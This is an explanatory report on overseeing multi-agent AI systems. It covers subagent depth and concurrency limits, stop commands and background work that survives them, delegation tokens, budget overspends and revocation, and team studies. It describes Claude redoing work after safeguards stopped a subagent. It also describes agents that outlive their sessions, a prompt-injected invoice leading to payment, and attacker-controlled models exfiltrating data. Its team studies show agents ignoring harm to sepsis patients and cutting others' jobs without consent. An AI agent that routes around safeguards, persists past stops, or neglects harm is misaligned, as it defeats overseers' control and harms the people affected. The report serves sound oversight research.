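| 7 August | The limit of 200 per session is gone |

The July limits look like a response to problems. Anthropic introduced the limit of 200 to stop "runaway delegation loops", and the limit of 20 so that one message could not start an unbounded number of background agents. Earlier that month, it had also made agents less likely to pass their entire task to another subagent, which adds a level to the chain without dividing the work. It later removed the limit of 200 so that long-running sessions could keep starting new agents.

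Anthropic set these limits for everyone who had not chosen their own. The default allowed five levels of subagents in early July, one on 22 July and three by the end of the month. Users can change the depth and the number of subagents running at once, but only if they know the limits exist.

OpenClaw changed its default depth limit by more. In February, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, a subagent could not start others unless the owner raised the limit. The highest setting was five, and the guide recommended two for most purposes. By September the default was five, so owners who had never changed the setting went from the lowest value to the highest. The default limits of five active children per agent and eight subagents at once stayed the same.

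### How many subagents five levels can hold

Suppose an OpenClaw agent starts five subagents, each of those starts five more, and so on down to the fifth level. The levels hold 5, 25, 125, 625 and 3,125 subagents, or 3,905 in all. A person who took a minute to read and approve each subagent's task would need about 65 hours, or more than eight full working days. Each subagent might then take dozens of actions that the person had not reviewed.

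If each agent starts *b* subagents and there are *d* levels of subagents, the total number of subagents is *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ. When *b* is greater than 1, this total grows exponentially with the depth limit.

| Levels, with five subagents per agent | Total subagents | Time to approve each task at one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 30 | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 155 | About 2.6 hours |
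| 4 | 780 | 13 hours |
| 5 | 3,905 | About 65 hours |

Four-fifths of the subagents in the full tree are on the bottom level, where the user's request arrives after passing through five other agents. An owner can also raise OpenClaw's limit to 20 active children per agent. A full tree would then hold 3,368,420 subagents, and approving their tasks would take a person working around the clock more than six years.

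The calculation shows why a person can't control delegation by approving every task, though few real tasks would divide so evenly and most would need only a handful of subagents. Instead of reviewing all 3,905 tasks, the person could approve the first five and limit further delegation below them.

A cap on how many subagents run at once can slow the work enough for a person to review each task. OpenClaw would let only eight of the 3,905 work at the same time. If each needed ten minutes, 48 would finish every hour, and the whole tree would take about 81 hours. One person could just about approve 48 tasks an hour, if they did nothing else. Claude Code's cap of 20 would let 120 finish every hour, twice as many as that person could read. The cap also limits how fast the agents spend money and how many someone has to stop in an emergency.

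The cap doesn't limit the total number of subagents, however. When one finishes, another can take its place, so 20 subagents at a time could complete 2,880 ten-minute tasks in a day. OpenClaw's limit of five per agent also applies only to active children. An agent whose first five have finished can start five more, so the total over a long run can exceed 3,905.

Anthropic's limit of 200 capped the total number of subagents until the user cleared the conversation, which restarted the count. With 20 ten-minute subagents running at a time, a session would have reached the limit in 100 minutes. That would stop a runaway loop fairly early, but it would also interrupt a large job that someone wanted done. A limit on time or money could cap the total without counting subagents. OpenClaw lets an owner set a time limit for each subagent's run, though in February the default was no limit. Even when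 set, the limit applies to one run and does not prevent the next.

Claude Code's cap also has exceptions. Anthropic says that Claude can resume a finished subagent even when 20 are already running, and the cap doesn't apply in sessions that use a mode called ultracode. It also doesn't cover workflows, a feature Anthropic introduced in May for spreading work across "tens to hundreds of agents". Workflows have their own limits. Users can also choose a general size for them, but that is advice to Claude and isn't enforced.

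### What a person can see

Claude Code shows running subagents as a tree below the prompt, with a count beside each one that has others beneath it. The user can open a subagent to read its transcript and send it instructions. Successful subagents disappear from the tree as soon as they finish but stay in the task list for another 30 seconds. Since 6 November, that list has also had a section for subagents that finished earlier in the session.

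The tree covers one session. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a screen that lists background sessions across all projects, with those waiting for an answer near the top. But subagents don't get their own rows, and a session open in another terminal doesn't appear until the user sends it to the background. A person looking at three rows might therefore be responsible for three agents or for sixty, and has to open each session to find out because no single screen shows them all.

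The text in each row is also a summary. While a session works, Claude Code updates its row from the session's own recent output, and a small model writes a new summary at the end of each turn. These summaries help users decide which session needs attention, but they're weak evidence of what a subagent three levels down has done.

OpenClaw's owner can list the current session's subagents with a chat command, read their logs, send them messages or redirect them. Each agent sees only what its direct children report, combines those reports and passes the result upward, so the owner of a five-level tree receives a summary of summaries. The logs are a better record for investigating a problem, but the owner has to know which ones to open.

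### What a stop reaches and what can outlive it

A cascading stop halts an agent and every subagent below it. Without the cascade, stopping an orchestrator could leave its subagents working with nobody waiting for the results. Stopping only a subagent can also fail, because the orchestrator still has the task and may finish it another way. On 6 November, Anthropic changed the instructions Claude Code gives Claude after safeguards stop a subagent. Claude should now retry with a narrower request or inform the user, instead of doing the work itself.

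In OpenClaw, the `/stop` command in the main chat halts the session's active subagents at every level. The owner can also kill one subagent along with everything below it. If some subagents keep running when someone resets a conversation, OpenClaw reports the failure before it clears the chat, so that the owner can find them and try again. Without that report, an empty chat would suggest that nothing was running.

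In Claude Code, a user can stop a subagent by selecting it and pressing a key. Claude cannot then restart it by sending it a message, because Claude Code rejects the message with a notice that someone cancelled the agent. Claude can, however, resume a subagent that it stopped itself. Anthropic's guide doesn't specify whether stopping a subagent also stops the ones below it, so a user who needs to be sure can check the agent tree afterwards.

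Esc, the most familiar stop key, no longer kills background agents. Before 18 February, a user could press it twice to kill them all. Since then, it has cancelled only what the main conversation is doing, and Anthropic has assigned Ctrl+F to kill the background agents. The company presented this as giving users more control, because they can interrupt the main conversation without losing work elsewhere. But someone who presses Esc in alarm may see the main agent stop and assume that the others have stopped too.

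Some work can continue after the agent that started it has finished or stopped:

- **Background commands.** A subagent can start a long shell command, such as a test or a file transfer, and end its turn while the command keeps running. Since 29 June, long-running commands and workflows in background sessions have also survived when the session's process stops, restarts or updates. That protects a night's work from a software update, but it means that killing the process from outside may not kill the command.
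- **Scheduled jobs.** A session that repeats a task on a schedule sleeps between runs, and agent view shows a countdown to the next one. Nothing is running during the pause, so a search for active agents could miss it. Claude Code can also schedule tasks in the cloud, where turning off the user's computer has no effect on them. Ordinary subagents don't get the tool for scheduling their own wake-up, and the classifier's rules against creating lasting access cover jobs set up through the operating system.
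- **Separate sessions.** A background session runs under a supervisor, a program that keeps it going after the user closes the terminal. Leaving such a session with `/exit` only disconnects the user from it. The user has to give it a stop command of its own, because it isn't part of any other session's tree. The same applies to a copy that the user makes with `/fork`, which starts with the conversation so far and the permissions granted in it, and then carries on independently.

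All of these are useful to someone who wants work to continue unattended, but they become a problem when the person who has to stop everything doesn't know they exist. At the furniture maker, for instance, the IT colleague might close the window running the invoice agent and go home, believing the agent was off. If it was a background session, it would keep working. Anthropic says that if the computer went to sleep, the session would resume when the computer woke.

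Stopping everything therefore takes more than one command. The person should stop the orchestrators first, so that they don't replace subagents that have just stopped, and then check the tree for any agents still running. Next, the person should stop the other sessions, the shell commands still running on the computer and the scheduled jobs, including those in the cloud. Practising this beforehand helps, because 20 subagents can do a lot of work while a person looks up which key to press.

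## Credentials that carry a person's authority down a chain of agents

Depth limits and stop commands work inside the program that runs the agents. A bank outside that program sees only a request and a credential, which proves that the sender may make the request. At the furniture maker, every agent uses the same bank login. The bank can't tell whether a payment came from the accounts manager or from a subagent three levels down, and the firm can't cut off that subagent's access to the bank without changing the shared login.

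Alternatively, each agent can carry its own credential, with a verifiable record of who authorised it and for what. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes this so that a service can verify that a request comes from an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

The proposal extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one online service limited access to their account at another. OAuth uses tokens, pieces of data that a program presents as its credential. The person logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who she is, and registers the agent there. She then signs a delegation token, which refers to one token that identifies her and another that identifies the agent. The delegation token also specifies what the agent may do and when its authority ends.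 A bank that trusts the identity provider can check all three tokens before it makes a payment.

South and colleagues want services to enforce the limits, since a limit that exists only in a prompt depends on the agent obeying it. People could still describe limits in ordinary language, and a language model would turn the description into formal rules for them to review and approve. The rules would mainly cover resources such as files and accounts, because ordinary software can enforce a list of resources far more reliably than it can judge whether a step belongs to a task.

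### How token exchange records the chain

The delegation token covers the step from a person to an agent. For the steps after that, OAuth has had a standard since 2020, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020). Suppose the finance director has authorised the invoice agent, which now hands a payment to a payment agent:

1. The invoice agent passes its token to the payment agent. The token names the director as the person the agent acts for, and the invoice agent as the current actor.
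2. The payment agent sends this token to an authorization server, which issues the firm's tokens, along with a token that identifies the payment agent itself. It asks for a new token to use at the bank.
3. The server checks both tokens against the firm's policy and either refuses or issues the new token, possibly with a narrower scope.
4. The new token still names the director. It lists the payment agent as the current actor and, nested inside that entry, the invoice agent as an earlier one.
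5. The payment agent presents the new token to the bank.

The token that identifies the payment agent is optional. Without it, the agent impersonates the director, and the bank cannot tell the two apart. A firm that wants to know which agent did what therefore has to set up its server to require both tokens.

Token exchange records the original chain in nested entries, although Prakash (2026) writes in *AIP* that it leaves no such record. Under the standard, however, earlier actors are "informational only", and the bank must base its decision on the current actor and the token's main contents. It can't refuse a payment on the grounds that the request passed through an agent it distrusts. The standard also allows authority to be narrowed at each step but doesn't require it, so a badly configured server could give the last agent all the director's authority.

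### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Token exchange involves the authorization server at every step, which is a burden when an agent starts dozens of short-lived subagents. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the server. The holder adds restrictions, called caveats, that no later holder can remove.

Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC, which computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The bank keeps a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon with an identifier and the code *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier). To add the caveat "payee is Bell Hardware", the invoice agent uses the existing code as the key for the next one:

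*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "payee is Bell Hardware")

It then passes on the identifier, the caveat and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀ to itself. The next agent can add another caveat in the same way, with *s*₁ as the key. When a request arrives, the bank recomputes the whole sequence from *K* and compares the last code with the one in the macaroon. To delete a caveat, a later agent would need the code from before that caveat was added, which it never received. The bank then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

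A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party. For example, the director could make the macaroon usable only with a confirmation from the finance department's server. The department could then stop payments by refusing to confirm them, even if the agent still held the macaroon.

Checking a macaroon requires the secret key, and anyone who has that key can also forge macaroons. Biscuits, a newer kind of token, use public-key signatures instead, so anyone can check a Biscuit without being able to forge one. Each restriction is a signed block added to the end of the token, written in a logic language that can express conditions such as "only these tools, and only before noon".

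Prakash builds an identity protocol for agents on Biscuits. In one example, an orchestrator starts with every tool and a budget of $5. It gives a research agent search, browsing and a budget of 50 cents, and the research agent gives a short-lived helper only search and 10 cents. Each agent that delegates signs its block and must state a purpose. When the helper finishes, it adds a record that it spent 3 cents. This record is only the helper's own report unless someone else verifies and countersigns it.

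In Prakash's tests, the software rejected all 100 attempts to widen a scope. Creating, extending and checking the tokens took about 2.4 milliseconds of a 2.7-second run, so speed is no reason to leave the checks out.

### Scope attenuation in a payment example

Scope attenuation is the rule that each step in a delegation chain may narrow the scope it received but never widen it. Let *S*₀ be the set of actions the person originally allowed, and let *R*ᵢ be the set of actions that the restriction added at step *i* permits. After *n* steps, the scope is

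*S*ₙ = *S*₀ ∩ *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

where ∩ means keeping only what is in both sets. If *t*₀ is the original expiry time and *t*ᵢ is the one set at step *i*, the token expires at

*T*ₙ = min(*t*₀, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ)

An intersection can remove actions but never add any, so every scope in the chain lies within the one before it. Madden (2024) gives the same rule for expiry in *Macaroons*, a talk on using these tokens with OAuth.

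Suppose the director lets the invoice agent spend up to €5,000 at three suppliers until Friday at 17:00. The invoice agent passes part of the work to a purchasing agent, which passes the work for one supplier to a payment agent. The invoice and purchasing agents both set some of the terms carelessly when they delegate.

| Agent | Terms set for it | What it can actually do |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Ash Timber, Bell Hardware, Cole Fabrics; €5,000; Friday 17:00 | The same |
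| Purchasing agent | Bell Hardware, Cole Fabrics, Dunn Glass; €2,000; Friday 20:00 | Bell Hardware, Cole Fabrics; €2,000; Friday 17:00 |
| Payment agent | Bell Hardware; €3,000; Thursday 12:00 | Bell Hardware; €2,000; Thursday 12:00 |

Nobody can pay Dunn Glass, because the director never allowed it. The payment agent's €3,000 limit has no effect, because the purchasing agent only had authority to spend €2,000 and couldn't pass on more. A payment of €1,800 to Bell Hardware goes through at 11:00 on Thursday, but the bank would refuse the same payment at 12:30.

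In a macaroon, a term that would grant more than the token already allows has no effect. Prakash's protocol instead rejects a token if any block tries to widen the scope. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents, which likewise refuses to start a child agent that requests more authority than its parent holds. Refusal can delay the work, but it alerts someone to the mistake. In *L3M*, the scope also includes the right to start children. An agent may be allowed to start none, only children that end when the call that started them returns, or children that persist.

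### Why small limits can add up to a large sum

The formula covers a single path from the director to one agent and leaves out agents on other paths. Suppose the invoice agent, with its €5,000 limit, starts five payment agents and gives each a limit of €2,000. Every token is valid because each limit is below €5,000, but together the five agents can spend €10,000, twice what the director allowed. If the invoice agent had passed on its full limit to each, they could have spent €25,000.

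Even one agent can overspend if the bank checks each payment separately. A caveat that caps a payment at €2,000 doesn't stop the agent from making ten such payments. Prakash states that the protocol's budgets are ceilings for each token and that the software running the agents must track total spending.

The invoice agent could instead divide the money, giving each payment agent €1,000. The subagents' limits, *b*₁ to *b*ₖ, must satisfy *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₖ ≤ *B*, where *B* is the parent's own limit. The agents then don't need to communicate, but a payment agent can't pay a €1,400 invoice even if the other four have spent nothing. *L3M* does something similar, lending each child its budget out of its parent's.

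The other solution is a running total that all five share, which the bank account can provide. In the second version of the furniture example, the agent paid from a separate account that never held more than a week's payments. If that account holds €5,000 and has no overdraft, the agents can't spend €10,000, whatever their tokens allow.

Software that keeps its own running total of spending can let agents overspend if it updates the total too late. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, reproduces one such failure. Several agents share a budget, and the program checks it before each call to a language model but records the cost only afterwards. While one agent waits for its answer, the others pass the same check against the same balance. If €2,000 remained in the director's budget, the program could allow two payment agents to spend €2,000 each.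 Checking the balance and reserving the money in one indivisible step prevents this.

A lost message can cause overspending even when the money has been divided correctly. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a budget of two payments, one for each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply never arrives, so the controller assumes that A has stopped running and returns its share to the common budget. B spends that share too, and then A's original payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments when only two were authorised.

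Zhu and Wang would keep the money reserved until there is proof that the payment did or didn't happen. If no proof ever comes, the system writes the amount off and nobody can spend it. They also show that agents that lose contact can't all keep drawing on the same remaining money without risking an overspend, so the system has to divide it before the connection fails. They tested the method with a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible states, and in small experiments with deliberate crashes, but not in a live deployment.

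### Budgets and session history in Bounded Agents

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) puts a gateway between the agents and their tools. For each session, the gateway keeps a signed record of the chain, its scope, what the agents have done and how much of the budget they have used. It checks every proposed action against this record, which the agents can't alter.

Each agent's spending count starts at the amount its chain has already used. If two payment agents have each spent €2,000 when the invoice agent starts a third, the third can spend only the remaining €1,000, even if its own limit is higher. Muruaga proves that the potential damage, measured by the resources an agent can reach and its remaining budget, cannot increase from one step of a chain to the next.

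This closes the gap in the director's budget only if the gateway charges all the payment agents to a single session total and decides on their payments one at a time, and if the firm adds a limit in euros. The proof covers one chain and doesn't explicitly address sibling agents that work at the same time, so five payment agents that start together would each inherit a total of zero. The euro limit is needed because the paper's budget covers things like delegation depth, irreversible effects and computing cost.

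The session history also lets the gateway forbid combinations of actions. An agent may need to read confidential documents and to send external email, but one that does both can leak the documents. Muruaga lets an administrator forbid the combination while allowing each action alone. When one agent delegates to another, the permitted actions shrink as in the formula above, and the lists of forbidden combinations accumulate. A longer rule can catch an agent that copies a document and then sends the copy.

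The proof that forbidden outcomes can't occur assumes that the list of combinations is complete and doesn't change during a session, that the gateway evaluates one action at a time, and that attackers haven't compromised the gateway.

Muruaga tested the system by assuming that an attacker already controlled the model. In simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, the test inserted the attacker's action right after the agent's first legitimate one. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the gateway and never with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attempts to destroy data, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to manipulate records.

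On another benchmark, the gateway stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the benchmark's attacks meant to cause direct harm succeeded, mostly because they needed only a single permitted action. An attacker could also evade the rules by reading a document in one session and sending it in another.

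The protection reduced how often agents completed their users' tasks, by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving risky actions and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those actions outright. Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks and used no data from real deployments. The results are good evidence that a gateway can enforce rules on a model that is acting against its user, but the 39.9% figure shows that much depends on the person who writes the rules.

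### Withdrawing authority from a shared agent

If the director changes her mind at 10:00 on Thursday, the payment agent's token is still valid until noon. A bank that checks only the token and its expiry time can't tell that she withdrew it. Revocation therefore requires either a short lifetime or a fresh check that the token has not been revoked. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour, which limits the delay but requires renewed authority for longer tasks. Birgisson and colleagues suggest remedies including macaroons that last only seconds and caveats that require recent proof from a revocation service.

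Revoking the director's token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens that agents obtained with it through token exchange, because a new token doesn't depend on the old one once the server has issued it. Implementers can add automatic revocation, but the standard doesn't require it.

A harder case is an agent that works for several people. Suppose the finance director has authorised the invoice agent, the operations manager has authorised a stock agent, and both of these agents use the same payment agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat such an arrangement as a graph, with an arrow for each delegation. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from someone entitled to grant it. If *G* is the graph and *e* the withdrawn delegation, the agents that lose authority are

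*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

reach(*G*) is the set of agents that some valid path reaches, and the backslash means "except those in". When the director withdraws her authorisation from the invoice agent, that agent loses its authority, but the payment agent keeps working because the operations manager's path still reaches it.

Liu and colleagues compared this rule with a cascade that revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation. They replayed workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another authorisation, their rule kept the agent working and the cascade cut it off. In all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached agents in another organisation, a cascade that followed only one organisation's records missed some of those agents.

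VERA's rule makes sense when the director no longer needs the service, since her decision shouldn't disrupt the operations manager's orders. But if she withdraws because the payment agent has started paying false invoices, the agent goes on paying them on the manager's authority. To stop it, she would need the power to revoke the agent itself, which Liu and colleagues consider appropriate when, for example, someone has stolen its key. The firm could also require every authoriser's continuing consent, so that any one of them could stop the agent, but this would need a different formula. Either way, the firm has to decide beforehand who may stop an agent that other people rely on.

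If the director and the manager both withdraw at the same time, a system that handles the requests separately revokes nothing, because each time it finds that the other path still exists. Liu and colleagues found that, in random graphs, handling requests separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of sampled combinations. The system has to remove all the withdrawn delegations first and then work out who is still connected. VERA also does not settle how quickly the bank learns of a withdrawal, and until it does, the agent can keep paying.

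### What a valid credential leaves undecided

A credential can show that the director allowed payments to Bell Hardware, but not that the firm ordered the hinges on today's invoice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this gap can lead to a wrongful payment. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The text of one message requests a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request, but not the read-only limit, to a finance subagent. The bank pays because the subagent holds a valid credential.

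Scope attenuation would have prevented that payment, because a subagent with read-only authority couldn't have made it. It wouldn't have helped if the user had asked the orchestrator to pay the invoices, since a false invoice from an approved supplier would have been within scope. Muruaga's gateway also compares each action with a declared task. But 14 of the 18 attacks that got past it in the simulated workplaces used the same type of action as the user's real task, such as adding a calendar event, so even with this check, someone still has to compare invoices with orders.

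A credential also does not settle whether the agent should exist. If the IT colleague at the furniture maker had issued a validly signed delegation token instead of handing over the bank login, the token would have passed every check in this section. The firm would be somewhat better off, because the token would show who had authorised the agent, for what and until when. But the colleague would still have decided to deploy the agent without asking anyone.

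All these methods also depend on agents using their own credentials. Surapani and colleagues warn of "shadow agents", unregistered agents that people run with shared keys or personal logins. They expect heavy procedures to make this worse, and recommend making a registered agent with narrow permissions easier to set up than an unregistered one.

### Standards and products in late 2026

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and pass tasks to each other through the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A). Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found no authentication on any of them. The MCP specification includes OAuth for servers that need protection, but using it is optional. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, reports that the two protocols standardise broad categories of permission and how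 the parties identify themselves. The finer limits described in this section come from separate research systems.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has several drafts on delegation chains. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone else. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a service to verify the nested record of earlier actors. It defines six versions, which differ in how much of the chain a service sees and whether the chain is only declared or also verified.

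These drafts are far from settled. An April version of the actor-chain proposal, the IETF's *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), says it should be cited only as "work in progress". Such drafts expire unless renewed. McGuinness's was due to expire on 1 November and the June version of the actor-chain draft on 17 December. Macaroons, now twelve years old, also had no formal standard as of Madden's 2024 talk.

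Cloud companies sell part of what a firm would need. Surapani and colleagues reviewed research and standards up to mid-2026, along with the access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents. These controls can identify an agent and restrict which kinds of tools or services it uses. They don't tie a request to a particular task, and the service that receives the request gets the agent's identity but not what the person behind it authorised. The researchers list enforcement at the moment of action among the main unsolved problems, along with limits on what agents can learn by combining information from sources they may each read. A furniture maker using one of these platforms could give its agent its own login and a short list of tools, but would still depend on the bank to enforce the list of payees and the weekly total.

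## Teams of up to 1,000 agents and who is responsible in them

Every agent in a team can hold a valid credential and stay within its limits while the team as a whole produces a bad result. The furniture maker's agents might each do their part correctly, and someone would still have to notice that the firm had paid for the wrong chairs. The accounts manager could do that with three agents, but no person can follow what a thousand agents are all doing.

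In an experiment Anthropic published in November 2026, one agent led 999 others for more than a day with no researcher steering them, and they finished the job. Virani (2026) writes in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* that OpenAI used a larger team that September, putting 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem for 88 hours. But Anthropic explained what people had decided beforehand, and it had already done nearly the same job with a researcher giving direction.

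### Two runs at Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Both of Anthropic's runs formalised existing mathematics. Imperatrice (2026) points out in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* that the result was therefore not a new proof.

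*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) gives the figures for both. The tokens in the table are the fragments of text that a language model writes, not credentials.

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 (one lead, 999 helpers) |
| Direction during the run | A researcher | None |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics | A shared database and code repository |
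| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About a third as many |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About a seventh as long |

The first attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, which links each statement to the smaller statements that agents have split it into. Agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on, and each statement had its own file, so agents didn't overwrite each other's work.

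Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) described the agents in this first run as working "largely autonomously", although a researcher was giving them direction. Readers can learn little from that phrase about who was in command.

The November run was faster, but the second team used a newer model, had many more agents, and started with 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first run had already proved. The difference in speed therefore doesn't mean that the researcher had been slowing the agents down.

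### What people settled before the November run

Anthropic's staff made these decisions before the 1,000 agents started:

- **Goal.** The team had to prove 60 statements, which were the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way. Anthropic also supplied the definitions, the 47 lemmas and a one-sentence sketch of the classical route.
- **Roles.** Anthropic told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts. It told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask it when a task was unclear.
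- **Isolation.** Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. It could reach the language model, the database and the repository only through a gateway that Anthropic ran.
- **Monitoring.** A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, much as in Claude Code's auto mode. A separate monitor reviewed the team's actions, though not in real time.
- **Test of success.** When an agent submitted a proof, a grader checked it.

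The lead decided how to divide the proof and who should do what, since Anthropic gave no other guidance on organising the team or proving the theorem. The agents also used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, so the lead did not have to relay every message.

During the run, the software around the agents sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, about one every hour and a half, each encouraging it to keep going. Anthropic's staff could presumably have stopped the whole team by closing the gateway, because no agent could call the model without it. They had stopped earlier teams for technical reasons. More than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on one shared machine ended in a stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

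Of the four powers, people held those over deployment, scope and shutdown. The lead had a large share of the power to delegate, but people had fixed the team's size and roles. Watching more closely would have added little, because one person awake for all 28.7 hours would have had about 1.7 minutes for each agent.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and warns that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options a manager sees, even if the manager still signs off. The distinction fits the lead's position. The lead had real authority over how the team worked but almost none over what counted as a proof, because Anthropic had fixed the statements and Lean checked the steps.

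### Why a team missed patients that one agent caught

Most jobs can't be checked by a proof checker like Lean. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model. In the basic version of the team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight programmers, who couldn't message each other.

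One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average.

Nobody could meet both. Catching 95% of 28 cases means treating at least 27 patients, so even a perfect program would cost

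(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between lives and money, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

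Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem than they would alone. Psychologists have studied this in bystanders to emergencies since the 1960s. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and check whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than a single agent did. Some agents noticed the harm and called it someone else's job, explained it away or ignored it.

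Across all five models, the share of cases caught was about 24 percentage points higher for the single agent's programs than for the team's. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to about 4 points. By that measure, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. The researchers assigned the team designs at random but only observed the behaviours, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

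They then tried ways of closing it. The next table gives the gain over the basic team for each arrangement they analysed this way.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 points | 62% |
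| One agent instead of a team | 24 points | 84% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. It hardly changed how often anyone tested the program, and seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious in their own module. Only the lead and the document together reliably brought the team up to the level of a single agent. The lead alone worked well with three models but inconsistently with the other two, and the document alone helped less.

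Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety, since each of eight agents with the same duty can still leave it to the other seven.

The evidence is weaker on the second software job, a news recommendation program for which the agents had to balance page views against misinformation. The team did worse by 12 to 17 points on four models and by 3 points on Mythos Preview. Combining a lead with a document was again the most reliable remedy, but testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16% of the gap, which wasn't statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility therefore accounts for most of the problem on the sepsis job but little of it on the news job. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest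 on news, so a customer can't predict a team's behavior from the model's capability.

Teams writing consulting proposals, some for unethical projects, also scored lower on ethics than a single AI consultant when they ran on Opus 4.1. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' scores above the single consultant's. Another model did the scoring, and every agent in the study was a Claude model.

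The experiment also leaves out a person who could have settled the matter beforehand. Someone at a hospital could decide how much the hospital will spend to avoid missing a case, and give the agents one goal they can meet. Without that decision, both the single agent and the team were choosing how many patients to miss. Adding a safety lead probably improves the choice but only moves it from one agent to another.

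### When each agent works for a different person

Srinivasan's agents all had the same employer. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied groups in which each agent serves a different person but all the agents draw on a shared resource. They ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each setting, they compared separate agents, with and without messaging, to one "coordinator" agent that served everyone.

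In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with jobs to run overnight, on a shared budget too small to run every job. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64%, while agents that could message each other reached 30% and agents that couldn't reached 7%.

Many agents did nothing. In groups of four that could send messages, 66% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 acted at some point, compared with 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI and Alibaba models stopped or cut back other people's jobs without the owners' consent about four to seven times per run, whereas those on Opus 5 never did. The runs with such interference usually scored higher.

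Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the result at every group size. Leads that were told to rank the jobs by value did better than the coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not when there were sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues think that without a lead, no agent takes responsibility for deciding what matters most.

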